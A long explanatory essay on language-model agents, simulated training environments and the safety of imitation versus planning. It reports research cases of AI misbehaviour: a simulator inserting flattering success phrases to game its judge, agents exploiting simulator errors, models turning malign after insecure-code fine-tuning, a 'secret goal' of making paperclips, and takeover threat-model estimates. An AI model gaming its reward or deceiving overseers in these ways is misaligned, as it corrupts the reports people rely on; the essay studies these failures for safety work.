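Prediction errors build up when each simulated step starts from the one before. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that ten steps in a row are right is about 60%, and for twenty steps it is about 36%. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99% would raise the ten-step figure to about 90%.

This calculation overstates the problem when errors don't matter, such as a button predicted in the wrong colour, and understates it if one error makes the next more likely, which Gu and colleagues observed. WebDreamer did best when it looked only one step ahead. When it looked further, GPT-4o began to generate useful actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every sequence looked fairly promising and the scorer could no longer distinguish between them.

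Looking only one step ahead keeps prediction errors from building up, because each new prediction starts from the real page, but it misses any harm that appears later. Accurate foresight over more steps seems valuable. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues without tutorials, the success rate was 44.7% with real screenshots from one step ahead and 48.0% with two steps. Some systems avoid the build-up of errors by having a language model write a game's rules as a program and then searching with that program. The program applies its rules exactly at any search depth, but a mistake in the rules would affect every branch.

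### How selection favours the scorer's mistakes

Comparing more imagined outcomes can lead to worse choices, even if the scorer is right on average. Suppose an ordinary action has a true value of 0.6 and the scorer rates it accurately. An unusual action has a true value of 0.4, but its score varies around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so it scores above 0.6 about 16% of the time. If the agent considers nine such actions, at least one scores above 0.6 about 79% of the time, and the agent then picks an action whose true value is only 0.4. Picking the highest score favors overestimated actions as well as valuable ones, and the actions that the scorer rates least reliably can be overestimated the most.

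Averaging several ratings reduces this problem if the errors are random, but it doesn't remove errors that the ratings share. Chen and Chen give an example in which Llama had to look at a CD under a lamp and was already standing at the bin where the CD lay. Without simulation, it scored taking the CD at 7.34 out of 9 and going to the bin at 6.82. It then predicted that going to the bin would lead it to discover the CD. The score for this pointless move rose to 7.47, and the agent chose it. When the note gave the true result, "Nothing happens", the score fell to 5.04.

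Llama described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked. The same model also scored its own predictions, so nothing in the loop corrected its optimistic errors. This resembles reward hacking but requires no training. The search finds an outcome that the model scores too highly, and a wider search has more chances to find one.

### A planner built from habits

The loop is a planner by the decision-time definition, but the steps of proposing an action, describing a page and rating the description can each be an amortised function, with no planning inside them. The predictions also influence the choice. When Chen and Chen reversed the outcome in each true note, so that successes read as failures and vice versa, accuracy fell by 7.5 to 9.8 percentage points. So a prediction can affect a decision even when it adds no knowledge.

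The habits still limit the planner, since it can choose only from the proposed actions. In the Android experiment, the candidates included the recorded action in only 56.1% of steps, so even a perfect scorer could not have matched it more often.

The goal of such a system is set in more than one place. The written prompt specifies the task. If the user asks for the largest disk instead of the cheapest, the scorer can immediately rerank the same imagined pages, which is how a planner passes a reward revaluation test. But the scorer determines what counts as success. If its instructions treated any order confirmation as a success, the agent might buy an expensive disk even though the prompt specified the cheapest.

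The weights determine which actions the model proposes and how it interprets words like "cheapest". They can also add preferences that nobody wrote down, such as the pull towards useless keys that Arghal and colleagues found. Developers can't read and edit preferences in the weights the way they can the prompt and the scorer's instructions.

### Goals and plans in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that "language agents" make a catastrophe much less likely. These systems keep their goals, beliefs and plans in text files and use a language model to turn them into actions. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where characters run by a language model record what they see and write a plan for each day. One of them, Sam Moore, decides to run in a local election and spends the day asking for votes.

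Their argument is that such agents reduce three problems of systems trained by reward:

- *Badly specified rewards.* Researchers once rewarded a robot for raising the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one. It flipped the brick over. A language agent can simply receive the instruction to stack the bricks, and its model knows that flipping isn't stacking.
- *Goal misgeneralisation.* An agent rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys for their own sake. A language agent would understand that keys are only a means, and would stop once it had enough.
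- *Opacity.* People can read a language agent's goals and plans, and stop it if it plans to seek power.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, which they restate on the assumption that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Carlsmith gives a probability of 0.4 that it is much harder to build systems that avoid seeking power than similar ones that don't, 0.65 that some systems then receive inputs that lead them to seek power, 0.4 that this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control, and 0.95 that this is an existential catastrophe. The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the first and third numbers to a tenth and halve the second, which gives 0.05%. If they instead halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, they get 1.9%. These reductions are their own judgements and include a guess that developers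 will mostly build language agents.

The argument depends on an agent's written goals and plans driving its actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which models wrote reasoning to justify an answer that the prompt had suggested, but didn't mention the suggestion. They reply that a language agent's prompts wouldn't be biased in this way, and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. Later experiments are harder to dismiss, because the useless keys are close to the case that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to handle. One agent studied by Liu and colleagues also acted against the task it had just correctly restated. These agents lacked Smallville's files of beliefs and plans, but a language model would still have to act on those files.

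Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether the language model inside an agent could pursue hidden goals of its own. They think this would be very difficult, because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent and because its weights don't change while the agent runs. To pursue a long-term plan, it would have to write that plan into a memory that people can read.

The first of these premises was already false for WebDreamer, whose prompt begins "You are an autonomous intelligent agent tasked with navigating a web browser". The second is still usually true, but it offers less protection now that developers use reinforcement learning on agent tasks before release. A model trained this way could bring a habit or goal into the scaffold without storing it in the agent's memory. This training also brings back the problem of badly specified rewards, which written goals were supposed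 to avoid.

Seth Herd's work points to a different concern, that the scaffold may add goal-seeking that the bare model lacks. He distinguishes three levels of agency. At the first, a system acts from habits that training has shaped to achieve some goal. At the second, it predicts the outcomes of its actions and selects the actions that achieve a goal. At the third, it first selects a future state that would achieve the goal and then plans how to reach it. WebDreamer's loop puts a language model at the second level. An agent would be at the third if it first decided which disk the user should own and then worked out how to get it. Herd worries little about how language models behave in their base form, because he expects developers to turn them into agents with explicit goals.

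Herd's concern is compatible with much of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case, because he compares an agent with the model inside it, while they compare language agents with agents trained by reward. A scaffolded agent could be easier to oversee than a reward-trained agent of equal ability and still be more dangerous than a language model that only answers questions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that building no agents may be safer, and recommend language agents to developers who will build agents anyway.

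## Training agents in environments simulated by language models

WebDreamer and its successors simulate outcomes each time the agent has to act. Developers can also use simulation to give an agent practice before release, and the agent can then act without simulating. The idea goes back to Dyna. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) describes Dyna as a single process that alternates between the world and a learned model of it. Sutton's 1991 paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, adds that the model may often be wrong.

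A Dyna agent could pass the door-swap test in the lobby even though it acts by lookup. Its walks from rooms 3 and 4 correct two entries in its table. If it then replays enough simulated steps before returning to the lobby, the value of room 1 rises towards 50, the value of room 2 falls towards 10, and the agent picks room 1. A language-model agent usually stops learning when its developers release it, so practice in a simulator can't help it adjust to a later change like this unless the developers update the simulator and train the agent again.

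### How a simulated environment works

An agent that learns by trial and error on live websites may buy things, submit forms or change accounts along the way. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, therefore replace the web with a language model during training. A typical system of this kind works as follows:

1. Developers collect records of agents using the real system. They fine-tune a language model to predict the next observation from the history and the latest action, or they simply give it the tool descriptions and an example in a prompt.
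2. A language model writes training tasks, usually by varying a few real ones.
3. The agent reads a task and a first observation, then chooses an action. The simulator writes the web page, tool output or user reply that would follow. This repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a step limit.
4. A language model reads the attempt and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
5. The training algorithm compares several attempts and adjusts the agent's weights in favour of the better ones.

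The last step of training is the same model-free update that developers use with real environments. But the experience came from a world model, so the agent is model-based by the training definition. Ding and colleagues call their method "genuine model-based reinforcement learning". The finished agent may still choose actions directly from observations.

This label depends on a fine distinction between training in the real environment and training in a model of it. OpenAI Five also trained inside a computer program, but that program was the game it had to win, so its training counts as model-free. A simulated shop represents a different system and can represent it inaccurately.

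### Simulated practice compared with real practice

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) describes DreamGym, a simulator built by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on recorded interactions. It generates written reasoning about an action's effects, then the next state and reward. It also retrieves similar past experiences to keep its predictions realistic. Its states are simplified. For example, a shop page becomes a list of items without the underlying code.

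DreamGym also generates new tasks from those on which the agent's results vary most. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the variance is p(1 − p). Four successes in eight attempts give a variance of 0.25, one success gives 0.11, and eight successes or eight failures give 0. Tasks with zero variance are useless to an algorithm that compares attempts, because no attempt does better than the average.

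These are the success rates for agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, using Group Relative Policy Optimization wherever the table mentions reinforcement learning:

| Training | Real steps used to train the agent | WebShop (shopping) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebArena-Lite (websites) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of recorded runs | 20,000 | 35.1% | 68.0% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning in the real benchmark | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
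| Reinforcement learning in DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then the real benchmark | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The zero in the third row doesn't count the real interactions used to build the simulator. The advantage on WebArena-Lite is also less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark has no reliable way to reset a website between attempts, which makes training on the real websites harder. Agents trained only in DreamGym failed at least 85% of WebArena-Lite's tasks with every network and algorithm that Chen and colleagues tried.

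The shopping results are more informative for classification. The agents that scored 65.0% and 63.9% started from the same network and used the same update rule, but under the training definition the first is model-free and the second is model-based. Someone who knew only that label could predict very little about how either agent would behave.

An agent can learn more by practicing in a simulation than in the real system. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, prompted OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate a set of office applications and judge the results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks that used one application, then tested it on real tasks that needed two or three. On two-application tasks, its success rate was 57.8% before reinforcement learning, 60.8% after training in the real software, and 64.7% after training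 in the simulation. On three-application tasks, the rates were 27.3%, 28.6% and 34.5%. One reason may be that the simulator departed from the real software by giving more informative error messages. The real software returned a short, fixed failure message, while the simulator returned an explanation that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent then corrected the time.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* is a much larger attempt, trained on more than ten million recorded interactions across seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and search engines. In one experiment it simulated 4,000 personal-assistant environments, a type absent from its training. An agent trained in them improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When an ordinary Qwen model simulated the environments instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8.

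Even the specialised simulator needed detailed instructions to be useful for training agents to use software tools. Without them, practice lowered the agent's score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5. The developers then gave the simulator a summary of the hidden state, such as what the databases contained, and told it which errors to introduce and what counted as success. The score rose to 36.1, and on a second benchmark from 21.5 to 33.8.

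### Teaching the agent itself to predict

In all these systems, the simulator is separate from the agent, and developers can discard it after training. Developers can instead train the agent's own network to predict the effects of its actions, using the outcomes of real interactions as training targets.

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), the agent tries alternatives to the expert's actions at points along expert demonstrations and records what happens. One version trains the network to predict these outcomes. Another has a language model explain why the expert's action was better and trains the agent on the explanations. Both versions also train on the expert's actions, and neither needs a reward. On household tasks in unfamiliar settings, the reported success rate was 64.1% for plain imitation, 70.3% with outcome prediction and 71.1% with explanations. When *Reinforcement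 World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reproduced the experiment, the figures were 77.6%, 78.1% and 82.3%, so outcome prediction was barely better than plain imitation.

Reinforcement World Model Learning itself needs no demonstrations. The agent acts in the real environment, and its network then practises predicting each next state from the history and the action, with written reasoning first. A separate, fixed network E converts the predicted state ŝ and the real state s into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is 1 if

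1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < τ

and 0 otherwise, where τ is a chosen threshold. Ordinary reinforcement learning on task success can follow.

| Training | Household tasks | Customer service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Predicting the exact text of the next state | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Reinforcement World Model Learning | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
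| Reinforcement World Model Learning, then task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The improvement seems to come from better knowledge of the environment. A control group trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting reached just 15.1% on the household tasks. The customer-service agent's rate of invalid tool calls also fell from 24.9% to 8.8% after it learned to predict.

Training on exact text made agents worse, and NVIDIA similarly found that training on the computer's replies harmed its finished agent. But *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites conflicting work by Shrivastava and colleagues, in which training an agent to predict terminal output during reinforcement learning roughly doubled its score on terminal tasks. The effect may depend on when the network learns to predict and what else it is learning at the time.

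*Qwen-AgentWorld* offers some evidence that an agent trained this way consults its predictions before it acts. The paper trained an agent only to predict environments, and the agent's success rate on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting an address. Before the training, the agent wrote that changing the delivery route would be enough, tried several variations of that fix and ran out of time. After the training, it wrote that the server would reject the unknown address before checking any route. It then added the address to the list of recipients and succeeded. Across the test, the share of written predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. The mail example looks like planning by the decision-time definition, but nobody altered the written prediction to test whether it determined the agent's choice.

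*Dyna-Mind* (2025) trains planning more directly. It builds search trees from real interactions, uses a language model to turn each tree into a single piece of reasoning, and trains the agent to write such reasoning itself. The agent therefore learns to write out the search, rather than just the moves the search selected, as AlphaZero's network did. This lets it compare outcomes in situations the trees never covered, if its predictions are accurate there.

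### Exploiting the simulator's errors

An agent trained in a simulator learns whatever earns reward there, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this a formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) but J_real(π′) > J_real(π).

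Suppose a shopping agent can either pay immediately or check its basket first, and its simulator never puts a wrong item in the basket. In the simulator, paying immediately succeeds in 95% of attempts and checking first succeeds in 90%, because the extra steps add chances for error. In the real shop, where baskets sometimes contain wrong items, paying immediately succeeds in 70% of attempts and checking first succeeds in 85%. Training in the simulator would teach the agent not to check.

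The paper proves that such pairs exist whenever the possible policies include every small variation on some policy, assuming finitely many states and actions. The only exceptions are when the policies have exactly the same ranking in the simulator as in reality, and when every policy is equally good. Reward hacking has the same structure, with a wrong reward function in place of a wrong world model, and the paper shows that any case of the second can be restated as a case of the first. World models are harder to make safe in one respect. If a designer is choosing from a finite list of policies, under mild conditions some imperfect reward function will never reverse their order, but there is no such guarantee for world models.

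The theorem shows that the simulator ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but it doesn't show that training will find that pair or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a safe horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation can't occur, which is a reason to keep simulated episodes short.

Experiments with robots show that the problem arises in practice. In *HaWMPO* (2026), a robot policy succeeded on 48.7% of tasks before practice in a learned simulator and 56.8% after it. Giving less weight to simulated episodes that appeared to contain hallucinations raised the success rate after practice to 63.7%. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a simulator may give high rewards to physically impossible movements, and that a checker may miss the same errors the simulator makes. One useful test described in the survey is to run several versions of a policy in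 both the simulator and the real world and see whether they rank in the same order. This checks directly for the reversals in the definition, but only among the policies tested.

For language models, the clearest examples involve the judge that scores the simulator's predictions. While learning to simulate, *Qwen-AgentWorld* began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predicted observations because they raised its score. The developers responded by basing a tenth of the reward on programmed checks and requiring exact matches wherever the correct output was fixed. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning*, success on household tasks fell to 3.6% when a language model graded predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, and this judge also sometimes rewarded answers written to exploit it.

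The same weakness arises when one language model both simulates the environment and decides whether the task succeeded, as o4-mini did in the office experiment. If the model wrongly simulates an action as working, it is likely to reward the agent for taking it. DreamGym's simulator started from Llama-3.1-8B, which often made this mistake in Chen and Chen's household game, although later training on real interactions may have reduced the problem. A scaffold that simulates outcomes receives the real result after each step, whereas an agent trained in a simulator may carry the mistake in its weights.

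### Inheriting the simulator's picture of the world

An agent trained in a simulator can also learn habits and beliefs that earn no unfair reward but fit the simulator better than reality. In a web-search experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the developers told the simulator to put only hints in its search results, so that the agent had to open pages to find complete answers. The agent opened about 2.5 pages per task before training. Training in the simulator raised this to 4.0, while training with a live search engine lowered it to 1.5, because real results often contained enough information.

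The developers wanted this habit, and the agent trained in simulation scored higher on a real search benchmark (50.3 compared with 45.6). But an agent could pick up habits that nobody chose in the same way, from accidental quirks of the simulator.

Simulated environments can also teach an agent false beliefs, because a language model that imitates a real search engine will invent plausible facts that the agent may later treat as true. The developers avoided this by making the training worlds openly fictional, with invented databases such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029. Since the answers exist nowhere else, the agent has to search for them instead of relying on memory, and it has no real facts to confuse with the invented ones.

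Simulated people cause a related problem because they tend to be too cooperative. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained a model of users on 384,000 real conversations. Agents succeeded much less often with this model than with GPT-4o prompted to act as a user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) separates differences in how simulated and real users behave from differences in how automatic judges and real people rate the result. The customer-service gains described above may not carry over to human customers, because a language model played the customer in both training and testing.

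### Moving to real systems

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Outside the simulator, an agent accustomed to tidy lists may meet a cluttered page (observations), look for a button that no longer exists (actions), have a payment fail for the first time (transitions), or satisfy a judge but not a customer (rewards). *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that synthetic environments often simplify tasks and can teach policies that fail elsewhere. Because mistakes in a simulator harm nobody, an agent may also learn to be careless there, and some agents have already mistaken real systems for simulations.

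The loss in performance varies. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a robot policy initially succeeded at one task 44% of the time. Training in three learned simulators raised this to between 63% and 71%, while training in the benchmark's own simulator raised it to 87%. DreamGym's agents applied skills learned on shopping sites to other websites, but their performance dropped sharply when they moved from websites to household tasks.

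A small amount of practice in the real environment helps considerably, as the last row of the DreamGym table shows. Ding and colleagues instead mix real expert attempts into the simulated training. Other developers update the simulator as the agent learns, because an improving agent will reach situations the simulator was not trained on, where its predictions are less reliable.

Another remedy is to keep the simulated world's state in a database or file, so that the language model doesn't have to remember it. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) has the simulator look up the current state and the rules reconstructed from real records before it answers. It also instructs the simulator to reproduce real failures and not to help the agent. *EnvSimBench* (2026) checks simulators against programs that can compute the correct next state. It notes that doing well on this test doesn't establish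 accuracy in environments with unwritten rules or where no program can supply the answer, which are the environments where developers most need a simulator.

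## Predictors trained by imitation as a third category

An agent that practises in a simulator still learns from reward. Pretraining involves no reward, yet it produces a network that can write working code and considerate emails. The network may never have computed what an email would lead to. A simpler explanation is that it learned to imitate the emails people write in similar situations.

### How an observation becomes an action

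Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how future systems might learn as the brain does, calls this process the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He stresses how little pretraining resembles human learning. When the next letter in a training text is "a", the update makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context. A person who hears a sentence learns to expect certain sounds, but speaking requires commands to the mouth, and no simple rule converts those expectations into commands. People also imitate because they want to. They become more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, and less likely if someone they despise does. A pretrained network imitates both people without any such motive.

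Imitation training differs from reinforcement learning in its update rule. Let θ be the network's weights and π(a | s) the probability the network gives to action a in situation s. The gradient ∇π(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest.

- Imitation: Δθ ∝ ∇ log π(a | s), where a is the word that a person wrote.
- Reinforcement: Δθ ∝ (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s), where a is an action that the agent itself took, R is the reward that followed and b is the baseline.

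The imitation rule contains no reward, so it makes the person's word more likely whether it led to a triumph or a disaster.

Suppose three coding agents all run the tests before they submit a change:

| System | Why it runs the tests | What would make it stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | It predicts that they may reveal a fault | A prediction that they won't |
| Reinforced policy | Attempts that included this step scored well | More training, in which the step doesn't pay |
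| Imitator | Programmers in its training text run tests at this point | A context in which programmers would skip them |

An imitator can be hard to tell from a planner by its behaviour. A programmer who reads that the test server is broken will skip the tests, so a good imitator of programmers will skip them too. It can therefore pass a revaluation test by copying people who would pass.

A base model is neither model-based nor model-free by the training definition, because it learned without a world model and without reward. Millidge's term "amortised" covers both imitators and policies trained by reinforcement, because both apply a function learned in advance. Imitation therefore explains where behaviour comes from, but not what the network computes when it acts. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that imitation explained 99% of the skilled behaviour of language models, though he thought reinforcement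 learning might one day reduce that share.

### Why imitation might be safe

Byrnes thinks this origin makes current language models much less dangerous than equally capable planners would be. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he accepts only two explanations for an AI that does something very impressive, such as running an innovative company for years. The first is that it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, which favours lying whenever lying works. The second is that it copies skilled people, most of whom aren't ruthless. He doubts that copying can take an AI far beyond human knowledge, so he expects developers to rely on search eventually.

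People who are kind in human text usually stay kind when circumstances change, and Byrnes argues that a network copies this pattern along with the competence. Suppose that of every 100 behaviours a network has learned, 80 are kind and would stay kind, two are kind only until betrayal becomes advantageous, and 18 are rude or incoherent. Training on human preferences can remove the 18, but it can't separate the two from the 80, because raters see the same kind behaviour in both. Removing the 18 raises the share of treacherous behaviours from 2% to 2.4%, but leaves the ratio of reliably kind to treacherous behaviours at the 40 to 1 that the network learned entirely from the text.

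Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a broader argument about extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, so any training that improves the imitation makes this outcome less likely.

Millidge reaches a similar conclusion in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* by comparing how each type of system uses more computing power. A planner searches further and may behave in ways it never has before. An amortised system gets closer to a fixed target, the probability of each continuation given its training data. If the data make dangerous behaviour very unlikely, more computation should make the system safer. The main remaining danger is misgeneralisation, in which the network gives dangerous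 behaviour a higher probability than the data support. Millidge also expects fewer sudden jumps in ability, and he concludes that developers should design the dataset as carefully as the reward.

The same reasoning implies a limit on what an imitator can do. Some people have proposed asking a future model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. Millidge replies that the training data contain only today's speculation about such a textbook, and that a better predictor would reproduce that speculation more faithfully.

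His condition about the data is demanding. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 in the data is followed by a dangerous reply. A weak network might give such replies a probability of 1%. A perfect one would give them 0.01%, which is a hundred times lower but still means about 100 dangerous replies in a million. The rate also depends on the prompt, and could be far higher after the opening of a crime novel. Misgeneralisation is a particular worry for language-model agents because they spend much of their time in long exchanges with tools, and little human writing resembles those exchanges.

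### Predicting people without resembling them

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that we shouldn't expect a network trained on human text to think like a human, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. An author can write "8,633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a network that has read only "8,633" has to factorise it to predict the rest. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, the network would have to anticipate the outcome of the experiment.

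Yudkowsky also argues that a mind able to predict exactly which mistake you will make need not be prone to it. He compares such a mind to an actress who can play a character less intelligent than she is.

Commenters objected that the post shows what the training task demands, but that a trained network may not solve the task perfectly. In the discussion, Yudkowsky defends the narrower claim that human ability isn't enough to do the task perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also separates the task from the system. It points out that people are predictors at one level too, since their brains predict their next sensory input, but nobody thinks this fully describes a person.

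Byrnes replies that Yudkowsky has human prediction in mind. A person can expect something and then decide what to do about it based on what they want. The actress, for example, knows what her character would say and then chooses to say it. Pretraining involves no such choice, because the model's prediction is already its output.

Byrnes's reply answers Yudkowsky's actress example but not his primes example. Yudkowsky's examples show that prediction can reward abilities beyond those of any author, but not that the network has aims of its own. They do weaken the hope that an imitator's competence and kindness will stay in the same proportion as a human's. A network that is superhumanly good at inferring what strangers think could produce unremarkable, human-like prose for years, and later training or a scaffold might then direct that ability to another use.

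Prediction might also require a planner inside the network, since guessing a chess player's move can involve working out good moves. Cohen and Hutter consider several arguments that such a planner would seize control, and give three main replies:

- The planner would only ever have seen its choices affect the computation that produces a prediction. The simplest model of its situation would stop there, and would give it no reason to think it could influence the outside world.
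- Working out a plan doesn't carry it out. The network may compute how to reach a goal, but it outputs only what the person would do.
- A planner that hides its aims during training has a single job, which is to approve the output of whichever part does the imitating. A constant "yes" would do that job equally well, so training should wear the planner away.

They don't consider the last reply conclusive, since it depends on the network's design. The first reply is also much weaker once developers reward an agent for the results of its commands, because a planner inside the agent would then have evidence that its choices affect something beyond the prediction.

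### Villains, fiction and other AIs

Even a perfect imitator with no goals of its own may have to imitate someone with bad goals. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) largely accept the pseudonymous writer janus's thesis that a predictor can simulate agents pursuing almost any goal. The prompt serves as evidence about the world the text comes from, and the network continues with whatever would be likely in that world.

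Hubinger and colleagues worry most about requests for better work than people can produce. In 1990, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players. By 2022, it almost certainly came from a computer. A request for a brilliant solution to some other problem could likewise lead a network to predict an AI's answer. Suppose that AIs write 1% of the relevant texts, and that a text contains a brilliant solution once in 1,000 times if its author is an AI and once in a million if its author is human. Given a brilliant solution, the probability that an AI wrote it is

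(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 91%

If the network also assigns a high probability to powerful AIs being deceptive, it may write what a deceptive AI would write. This could happen even if the training data contains no examples of such an AI and the network is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare trusting such a network to trusting a human researcher who is trying to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. They recommend prompts that suggest the text was written by a human in a world without advanced AI.

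Cohen and Hutter answer the most extreme version of this worry. A novelist can write about an AI that takes over the world, but the novel won't contain a plan that works, because the novelist doesn't know one. An imitator of novelists wouldn't produce one either. This argument is much less reassuring about ordinary harm than about takeover. A human author knows how a resentful employee might delete a company's files, and if the network writes the command while playing that employee, the scaffold will run it.

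Fiction about AI has affected real assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard goal of the AI in takeover stories. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training after pretraining encouraged this goal. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which adding descriptions of malign AI behaviour to pretraining made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. This supports Millidge's emphasis on the dataset, but it also shows that an imitator learns from more than the conduct of decent people.

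### A predictor playing an expert planner

Suppose a prompt introduces a veteran logistics officer who has to get medicine through a flooded region. The network writes down three routes, estimates the delay on each and chooses the fastest. If the comparison determined the choice, its process counts as planning under the decision-time definition. But the network compared routes only because such an officer would, so it is still an imitator.

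The goal belongs to the character, so a new prompt about a retired officer tending a garden removes it, whereas a planner whose objective is to deliver medicine would keep that objective. The officer also has human limits on effort. Cohen and Hutter describe human means-end reasoning as good but a bit lazy, unlike reasoning that would use every available resource. An officer in a realistic text settles on a good route and doesn't seize the region's ambulances to save another hour. The character's plans can also be only as good as the network's predictions, however expert the prompt makes the officer sound.

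A scaffold that searches can remove these human limits. Suppose the imitated officer would propose seizing the ambulances once in 100 attempts. A single attempt will probably be harmless. If the scaffold collects 100 independent proposals, the chance that at least one includes the seizure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A scorer that ranks proposals only by speed will then choose it. The system therefore chooses the seizure far more often than the officer would, even though each proposal imitates the officer faithfully. So the safety argument for imitators doesn't automatically cover agents such as WebDreamer that choose among many suggestions.

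### A predictor trained to play one character

Most people meet language models as a chat assistant with a name and a fairly constant personality. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate a great many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If c is a possible character, x a prompt and y the reply that training reinforces, then roughly

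P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c | x)

Suppose the network assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being a conscientious engineer and 2% to it being a saboteur. When a user asks for ordinary code, the engineer writes insecure code 1% of the time and the saboteur 50%. After one example of insecure code, the probability of the saboteur rises to 51%, and after two it rises to 98%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it, and the probability of the saboteur would have stayed at 2%.

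In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models' outputs began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. This broader change didn't appear when researchers used similar examples in which the prompts asked for insecure code. In an affected version of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in its pretraining text. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a character that the network could already imitate.

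So the ability to play characters survives fine-tuning, but the chosen character can change after quite narrow training, or without any training. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of several models that tracks how much the model is behaving like an assistant. The direction existed before the models became assistants, when it represented helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the assistant end, and it then behaved less like the Assistant. *Brain-inspired LLM alignment* argues that fine-tuning can't confine a pretrained network to a single robust pattern of behaviour, citing the continuing success of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

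In other tests, the Assistant character persisted even when the model was writing the user's words. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask a harmless question about dice if it lands heads or request a program to poison a city's water if it lands tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained network it was built from typically gave the two results about equal probability.

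A pure predictor should give each side of a fair coin equal probability, so the result counts against the view that fine-tuning leaves a neutral simulator and changes only the character inside it. Marks and colleagues call this the operating-system view, because the network runs the character as a computer runs a program. The opposite extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, which holds that the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. They argue against strong versions of the shoggoth view by pointing out that the fine-tuned model mostly behaves like a pretrained one outside conversations. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a programming file.

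They also describe a system between these extremes, which learns which character to play. Suppose developers reward an assistant for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to be flattering with one user and argumentative with another, depending on what holds each user's attention. Each reply would still imitate something a person might write, but past rewards would determine which character the network played. No character would have engagement as its goal, so examining the Assistant's personality could miss what the system as a whole had learned to do.

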